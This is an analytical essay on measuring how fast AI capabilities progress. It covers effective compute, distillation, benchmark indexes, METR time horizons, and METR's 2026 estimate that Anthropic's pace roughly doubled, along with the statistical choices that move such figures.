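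The choice of measure also affects when progress seems to have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The loss figures cover one company and the index covers the whole industry, but a measure that ignores reinforcement learning would have missed much of the earlier change anyway. Reading the factor of seven as a speedup in progress also assumes that equal falls in loss are equal steps, but loss has a floor, and nobody knows exactly where it is.

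### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Davidson and colleagues examined Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers trained on answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests with about a tenth of the training compute, a gain of 10×. Pre-training and fine-tuning Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train GPT-4, which was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimates Davidson and colleagues used, about 240 times as much.

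Counting all of GPT-4's compute toward Orca would be unfair because GPT-4 had millions of other uses, but counting none of it is equally arbitrary. If GPT-4 had existed only to teach models like Orca, its compute would have had to be split among about 27 of them before the gain rose above 1×. Published estimates of software progress omit the teacher's compute, so a distilled model looks as if its developers had found a much better way to train.

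Epoch AI explains that better software normally lets a developer reach a higher capability with the same compute. Distillation does this only up to about the teacher's level. Davidson and colleagues noted that it can't improve the largest models because there is no better model for them to learn from. Distilling a small model is therefore catch-up progress, not frontier progress.

Synthetic data, which is training data generated by models, does not always have this limit. In another experiment that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, models wrote programming puzzles, attempted solutions, ran them, and trained on the ones that worked. The smallest model improved by more than it would have from a 22-fold increase in compute. Because running the programs showed which solutions were correct, the method doesn't need a stronger teacher and could in principle improve frontier models. But the reported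 figure of 0.04% of the original training compute covers only training on the finished puzzles, not the compute used to generate them, including all the failed attempts.

Current models combine these methods in ways that are hard to separate. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for its reasoning model R1, partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1, so the baseline already includes some of the benefit of reasoning. Epoch AI gave this as one reason why a gain from V3 to R1 would be hard to interpret.

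### Effective compute as a safety threshold

Governments and AI companies have used compute to decide which models need safety tests. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in an online post that effective compute, or "effective FLOP", is a poor basis for this. The multiplier that converts actual compute to effective compute depends on the benchmark, the scale and the reference method, and companies using the unit often stated none of these. Anthropic's policy at the time defined effective compute as the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning, and suggested tracking loss on a test set. It did not specify which techniques counted as the baseline or how to treat improvements that leave loss unchanged. OpenAI's policy required new evaluations after a twofold increase in effective compute but did not define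 the term.

Larsen added that the unit would get harder to use as models changed. A system might reason better than its predecessor but recall fewer facts, and one multiplier can't describe both changes. He proposed using scores on a simple benchmark to trigger thorough safety tests instead, for example after every five-point rise. He accepted that companies can game benchmarks more easily than they can hide compute. But effective compute depends on a benchmark too, so a company could make its model do badly on that benchmark and claim to have barely scaled up.

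A five-point trigger avoids the conversion to compute, but it stops working once models max out the benchmark. A developer also knows the planned compute before training a model, but learns the benchmark score only afterward.

When a reader asked Larsen why regulators shouldn't simply use actual FLOP, which is a matter of fact, he replied that a US executive order did so, but that after a large algorithmic improvement two models with the same FLOP could differ greatly in capability. The 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, many far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pre-training would come under strain as companies turned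 to reasoning at answer time.

Larsen has since supported a limit with some of the same flaws. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered the simplest form of Pachocki's idea, a ban for some months on training models with lower perplexity. They pointed out that a company could cheat with a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also thought that post-training alone might turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. Still, they favored the limit, because it would slow development somewhat and other rules could fill the gaps. Their position is consistent with the earlier post. A limit can be useful even if it misses some kinds of progress, but a unit that misses them can't measure how fast AI is progressing.

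Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference, and Larsen and colleagues expected that a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

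### When the old method can't catch up

A compute-equivalent gain assumes that enough compute would let the old method match the new one. Larsen described how the unit exaggerates progress as this assumption weakens. If the LSTM's performance curve flattened at large scale, switching to a Transformer could count as a millionfold increase in effective compute, even if the two models differed little in capability.

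One of the estimates from 2023 shows how this happens. LATS, a program that lets a language model search through possible sequences of actions, beat a simpler agent by 39 points on a question-answering test. GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain as 10^(39/15), or about 400×. They called the figure very uncertain, since the slope came from only two models. The same 39 points give quite different gains if compute helps a little more or less:

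| Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute-equivalent gain of LATS |
|---|---|
| 20 | 89× |
| 15 | 400× |
| 10 | 7,900× |
| 5 | 63,000,000× |
| 0 | undefined |

The new method is equally good in every row. The gain grows because the old method gets worse at using compute, and in the last row no amount of compute lets it match the new one. Davidson and colleagues left the gain blank for several agent programs because a language model on its own can't run code or browse the web, however much compute its developer uses for training. They suggested comparing two agent designs instead, which gives a finite number but doesn't measure the value of having an agent rather than none.

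The implied compute can also be impossible to use long before the curve flattens. Epoch AI noted that a very large gain may correspond to a training run that couldn't be carried out, because there isn't enough text in the world for pre-training many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

A new paradigm would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. An improvement in capability is guaranteed to show up in effective compute only if the old methods remain the reference. Suppose each doubling of compute helps a new kind of AI as much as a 1,000-fold increase helps today's AI, and the new algorithms then become 100 times as efficient. The gain is 100× measured within the new paradigm but about 10²⁰× measured against today's methods, because 100× is about 6.6 doublings and each is worth 1,000×.

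If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, a gain of 10²⁰ equals about 18 years of progress, while a gain of 100× seems to equal less than two. The second figure is too small because it combines a gain measured in the new paradigm with a growth rate measured in the old one. Measured in the new paradigm, a normal year was worth only 1.28×, so a gain of 100× is also about 18 years. The two references agree as long as both methods keep improving with compute at steady rates. If the old method has a ceiling and the new one passes it, only the new paradigm can serve as the reference, and the years before the new paradigm have no well-defined rate.

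A single benchmark that the old method could never pass also makes the average gain across benchmarks infinite. Leaving that benchmark out gives a finite average but removes the kind of task on which the new method helps most. Two new methods that both exceed the old method's ceiling get the same value, infinity, even if one exceeds it by much more.

The backward gain, which is how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one, stays finite in these cases. If an old method never scores above 60 and needs 100 units of compute to reach that score, while a new one scores 60 with one unit and 75 with ten, the backward gain is 100×. It would still be 100× if the new method scored 95 with ten units, because the backward gain doesn't measure improvement beyond the old method's best score.

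## Acceleration in public benchmark indexes

The best ECI score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. One year at the later pace equals 1.9 years of progress at the earlier pace (15 ÷ 8), but only one year at its own pace. It equals 1.3 years at the average pace of a base period with equal time before and after the change (11.5 points a year).

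The figure of 1.9 reflects a single change of pace. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, each future year will also equal 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone who sees that number several years in a row could easily conclude that progress is still accelerating.

### Testing for a change of pace

A line with a bend nearly always fits past data better than a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the points. So in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted the scores of models released after those it was fitted to.

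The researchers used four metrics. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. They built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath, and the fourth from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code. They fitted eight curves to each metric:

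| Curve | Pace of progress it implies |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, or one change at a date the fit chooses |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
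| Power law | Rises at a rate set by the fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

Because the time-horizon metric is a logarithm, a straight line means a constant doubling time, while the exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day. The fourth did the same but drew a sloping line between record-setting models, so that a company couldn't appear to speed up just by releasing models more often.

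The researchers tested each curve by fitting it to the earliest models and predicting the later ones, then repeating the process with one more observation added each time. For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions for the six months after the fitted data. They also removed single models, or a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

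On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several other curves that bend upward also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

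A one-time jump in benchmark scores adds to the measured years of progress only in the year it happens, while a steeper trend adds to them every year. Suppose the old trend rises 8 points a year, and reasoning models start 6 points above it and improve by 20 points a year. The best score could then gain 26 points in the first year, or 3.3 years of progress at the old rate, and 20 points in the second, or 2.5 years. The extra 0.8 years came from the jump, so a forecaster who extended the first year's pace would overestimate later progress.

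WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, tests something developers have not been training for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily go unnoticed. The result is weak evidence that progress on such tasks stayed steady.

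The three metrics that accelerated are also not independent evidence of a speedup. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, and all three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and so suit reinforcement learning. Developers have also deliberately worked on both fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. It wanted to include other fields, but too few benchmarks cover a long enough range of models. All four metrics also rest on logistic curves, so the study can't show whether equal steps in a score are equal amounts of progress.

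The choice of comparison models can affect apparent progress as much as the choice of benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's index it looked like six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks. A commenter replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google.

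If the commenter is right, the different benchmarks can't explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that one chart compares Mythos with the whole industry's best models and the other compares it with Anthropic's earlier ones. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up. He adds that Mythos might take another month to become fully available, in which case the six months of progress took three months instead of two.

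### Shorter doubling times

Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up by a similar amount. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. The evidence was thin at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 online post, says that it consisted of only six data points.

The post then put the new doubling time at about 3.5 months, midway between four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. At that pace the horizon doubles 3.4 times a year and grows about 10×, compared with 1.7 doublings and about 3× at the old pace, so one year at the new pace equals two years at the old one. If the faster pace lasted two years and then ended, horizons would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a lead of two years at the old pace.

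The ECI gives nearly the same result. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as they roughly did at the index's launch, a rise of 8 points a year means a doubling every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year means a doubling every 4 months. Lewis argues that both measures may have shifted toward multi-step tasks at the same time, which would make their agreement less reassuring.

The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time, as METR found when it revised its test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and changed the description or human time of 53 others. METR also moved to different testing software, which accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in the results.

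| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Years of progress per year, old tasks | Years of progress per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The last two columns use the 196-day trend as the base rate. That trend includes the recent fast years, so the recent pace would look even faster against a base that ended in 2023. In the first row, METR joined two series because it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old estimates.

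The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR says progress since 2023 is 20% faster under the new tasks, but the doubling time is a fifth shorter, which means about 26% more doublings a year.

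METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different underlying trend. It considers this a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule, and thinks the better tasks are worth the change. Although the revision made the overall trend steeper, it made the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 smaller. The horizon went from 138 to 289 minutes on the old tasks and from 214 to 320 on the new ones. At the 196-day doubling time, those gains equal about seven months of progress on the old tasks and less than four on the new ones. The two models came out about three and a half months apart, so progress between them was about twice as fast as the long-run trend on the old tasks and almost exactly on trend on the new ones.

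Errors in how long people need for the tasks affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and tasks for which METR had only an estimated time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

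As Lewis argued, an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor leaves the trend unchanged, but an error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and so are the horizons of recent models.

The flat stretch Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks is a distortion that does depend on length, and it may have affected the apparent speedup. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. That is 3.3 doublings, of which 2.3 lie below 30 minutes, where each doubling took a smaller improvement than usual. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 could come from models crossing this easier part of the scale. Fithian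 and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar, but some readers see a difference in the newest models. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50%, and on or slightly below it at 80%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, grown quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. On that reading, the change was mostly a temporary speedup that left the models above the old trend line, and the pace of two years of progress per year did not last.

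### Running out of long tasks

Opus 4.6 also shows that time horizons are hard to estimate when a model can do nearly all the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks and often used guessed human times for them.

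The interval is very wide when expressed in years. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. At a doubling time of 196 days, Opus 4.6 advanced by about eight months of progress if its true horizon was 12 hours, about three weeks if it was 5.3 hours, and two years if it was 66 hours. Both models attempted the same tasks, so some errors probably affect both, and the uncertainty about the gap between them may be smaller. But the plausible answers differ so much that we clearly can't tell from one release whether the pace has changed.

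METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that people could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. The longest task took only 30 hours, while Todd projected that Mythos would have a horizon of about 40.

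Like those on any benchmark near its maximum, the scores can hide a real improvement or make a few extra successes look like a large one. Analysts must then either drop the newest models from the trend, which removes the most recent evidence, or keep estimates that depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

METR's November update added longer tasks and open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers but did worse on tasks requiring judgment. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

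The designs have improved, though. A year earlier METR rated them "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". These ratings show direction but can't be converted into years, because nobody has defined how far apart they are. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. As METR makes its test longer, it will probably have to rely more on estimated human times and judged results, so the acceleration in its best-measured tasks will cover less and less of what people want to know.

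### Indexes and real work

Company data can help check whether a horizon measured on benchmark tasks predicts performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons he derived from ECI scores with internal figures from an OpenAI report and from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% reliability, the horizon derived from ECI scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's models achieved on the company's own tasks. For Google's models, it was 41 times as long.

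Those ratios compare each company's internal results with the index score of the corresponding model. Naam also compared the internal results with the best model available on 1 September, for which the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' own horizons were only about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI has acknowledged the gap, though the ratios are Naam's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. According to Newsroom America's summary, the models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to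 four hours. OpenAI's agents can therefore handle tasks of a couple of hours at a success rate of roughly 50%, but only tasks of minutes at 80%.

A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 2.7 years of progress at the 196-day doubling time and 1.2 years at the 89-day one. A constant gap, however large, wouldn't affect the measured rate of progress. If every real-work horizon were a thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both would double equally often, and a year at twice the old pace would still be two years of progress.

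Naam's more important finding for acceleration is therefore that the gap has grown. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If that continued, the indexes would overstate the pace of progress on real work as well as its level. But the record covers only four months at one company. Employees may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and human times might not fully capture the extra difficulty.

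One of the three objections that Naam's essay addresses is that the ECI might not be the best measure. The horizon of 26.7 hours is certainly a weak point, because it was converted from an index score and is far beyond the 16 hours up to which METR trusted its own measurements. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41.

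The remaining objection is that some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible, which could have a large effect. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, roughly a twelfth of its 50% horizon. If success followed the same logistic curve on real work, the 94% horizon would be another twelve times shorter. Impossible tasks would then account for a twelvefold difference, reducing the unexplained gap from 33-fold to less than threefold.

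METR had expected gaps of this kind. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to read a horizon in hours as the length of a job that a company can hand over to an agent, but how far the comparison undermines the trend is much less clear.

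### Months behind

People also use time to compare developers or countries, by saying that one is a certain number of months behind another. The lag can come from matching release dates, or from dividing a gap in scores by a rate of progress. Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 ECI points, or four months, since January 2026 comes from matching dates. Dividing the same 8 points by the rates in this section gives quite different lags:

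| How the 8-point gap becomes months | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Matching release dates | 4.0 |
| ECI trend since April 2024 (15 points a year) | 6.4 |
| ECI trend before April 2024 (8 points a year) | 12.0 |
| Time horizon since 2024 (doubling every 89 days) | 4.7 |
| Time horizon since 2019 (doubling every 196 days) | 10.3 |

The last two rows treat 5 points as one doubling. The lag from matched dates is the shortest because the leading models had recently been improving quickly. They gained eight points in four months, a pace of about 24 points a year, well above the trend of 15. Closed models may have sped up in 2026, or a large jump may have fallen within those few months.

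A developer can therefore become fewer months behind the leader without closing the gap in points. Suppose a follower stays 8 points behind while the leader's pace rises from 8 points a year to 15. The lag falls from 12 months to 6.4 once the leader has gained 8 points at the new pace. If the follower instead reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, its lag in months is constant, but the gap grows from 4 points to 7.5. Anyone who compares this year's lag with last year's needs to know whether the leader's pace changed in between.

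A model's lead in months also depends on which benchmarks are counted. Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general score. *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At 15 points a year, that model is four months further ahead in mathematics than overall. A developer that concentrates on one field can match the leaders there while being months behind on the full index.

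Developers can also train specifically for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the true gap may be wider than 8 points. If the practice added 3 points to the open models' scores, the true gap would be 11 points, and at the recent pace of about 24 points a year, the lag would be about five and a half months instead of four.

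## The 2026 measurements of Anthropic's rate of progress

Anthropic tracks its own pace with a slope ratio. Its researchers plot AECI scores against time, pick a breakpoint, fit one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that each year since the breakpoint has brought as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. The ratio depends on the breakpoint, the models and the curve underlying the scores. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and METR produced ratios from 1.1 to 4.3 for Anthropic's progress.

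### Two breakpoints in one system card

Anthropic published two ratios in April in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through the figures:

| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
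| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model hardly changes the slope before it but more than doubles the slope after it. A line that starts at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, is based on little more than that model and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Its slope is in effect the gap between two models expressed as an annual rate.

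The essay's estimates of the two scores, read off Anthropic's chart, are roughly 153 and 161. Eight points in two months is 48 points a year, or about 3 times the old slope. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the ratio would have been 2, and a month earlier it would have been 6. A rate taken over two months is therefore very sensitive to announcement dates, which depend on safety testing and business plans as well as research.

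Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. A commenter on the essay quoted the Opus 4.7 system card, in which Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above, within the margin of error. At that slope, Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the line and Opus 4.7 about four weeks. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it set no record, and Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring a company's best model, but it means the ratio does not reflect the evidence that Anthropic's other new model was on the old trend.

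The base rate also changed. Both cards have a line ending at Opus 4.6, but its slope is 15.7 in the first card and 13.6 in the second, released nine days later. This makes a "year of progress" at Anthropic 13% smaller in the second card. Anthropic may have changed the benchmarks in the index or the models in the fit.

The length of the jump in months also depends on how it is calculated. Eight points at 15.7 points a year equal six months of progress. Adding Mythos Preview's five-month lead over the line in the Opus 4.7 card to the two months that had passed since Opus 4.6 gives seven. Multiplying two months by 4.28 gives 8.6, the figure in the essay's title. The author noticed the mismatch and suspected an error in reading the chart. The mismatch could also arise because a fitted line need not pass through Opus 4.6's own score.

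The essay then converted the 8.6 months into a time horizon. At one doubling every three months, Mythos Preview would be 2.9 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6, and its horizon would be 87 hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Converting the eight-point gain instead gives 1.6 doublings and a horizon of about 36 hours. This assumes that an AECI point is about the size of an ECI point and that five points equal one doubling. The author thought the jump was probably an outlier, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

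Later cards gave lower figures than 1.86. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, cites about 1.7× from the system card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest size, and "at least" 1.5× from the card for Opus 5.5. These two figures don't show that the pace changed between the cards, because the 1.5 is a minimum and may be Anthropic's overall estimate of the speedup instead of a ratio of slopes.

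In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

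### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa reports, neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. It also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

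METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Release dates give the right slope only if the delay between internal use and release stays constant. If that delay grew from one month to four over a year, twelve months of internal progress would span fifteen months of release dates, and a true pace of 29 points a year would look like 23. The ratio to an earlier pace of about 15 points a year would then fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

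METR's main result is that Anthropic's pace of progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

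Outsiders can examine the AECI analysis but little of the other evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so it probably would not have settled the matter either. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which companies rarely share. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so it is a poor check on a ratio of capability scores.

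### What the figure of 1.9 depends on

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models in the fit or from the assumptions that turn benchmark results into scores. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling of the rate of progress. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

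A model's score on a benchmark is roughly the share of tasks that are easy enough for it, so the assumed spread of difficulty, like the choice between a logistic curve and a straight line, determines how much a gain near the top of the benchmark counts. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so recent models are the ones scoring near the top. A different assumption therefore changes the slope since October 2025 more than the slope before it. This is an example of Lewis's objection to capability scales in real data, and it is a more serious limit on the 1.9 than the published interval.

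When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the later climb was not real improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that the other companies' scores are misleading. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 is probably too high, and if the second is right, the 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic.

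METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing part of the research. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year of progress per year, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% applies to October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year, so multiplying them does not give the progress AI contributed over that year.

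Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is an estimate of researcher uplift, not of progress in the company's models.

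### Changing the base period

METR's base period covers nineteen months. The ratio of 1.9 and the recent slope, which dprkay gives as 29 points a year, imply a base rate of about 15.3 points a year. Dividing the same 29 by other published slopes for Anthropic gives a range of answers:

| Base rate | Points a year | Years of progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to Opus 4.6, from the Opus 4.7 card | 13.6 | 2.1 |
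| METR's period, March 2024 to October 2025 (implied) | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Models up to Opus 4.5, from the Mythos Preview card | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Models before Mythos Preview, from dprkay's fit (implied) | about 17 | 1.7 |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have revised the index between April and November. Still, it suggests that any ordinary choice of base from these data gives a figure near 2, and that the assumptions about task difficulty affect the figure far more than the choice of base does.

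A base calculated from only part of METR's period could differ more. Cotra's comparison with the previous twelve months, for example, would leave out the seven months from March to October 2024. METR warns that Anthropic's historical rate may have been unusually slow, and Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. In an invented example, Anthropic gains 20 points a year for the first seven months and 12.5 for the next twelve. Its average over the nineteen months is 15.3, the same as METR's implied rate.

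| Base period in the invented case | Base rate | Years of progress at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All nineteen months | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Last twelve months | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| First seven months | 20 | 1.5 |

A policy that compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, as Anthropic's does, could use the last row.

Starting the base period before March 2024 could raise the ratio, but that isn't certain. Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to April 2024, so METR's base period falls almost entirely in the industry's faster years, and an earlier one would include slower years. If Anthropic's own pace had also doubled in 2024, a base period of 2022 and 2023 would raise the ratio from 1.9 to about 3.6.

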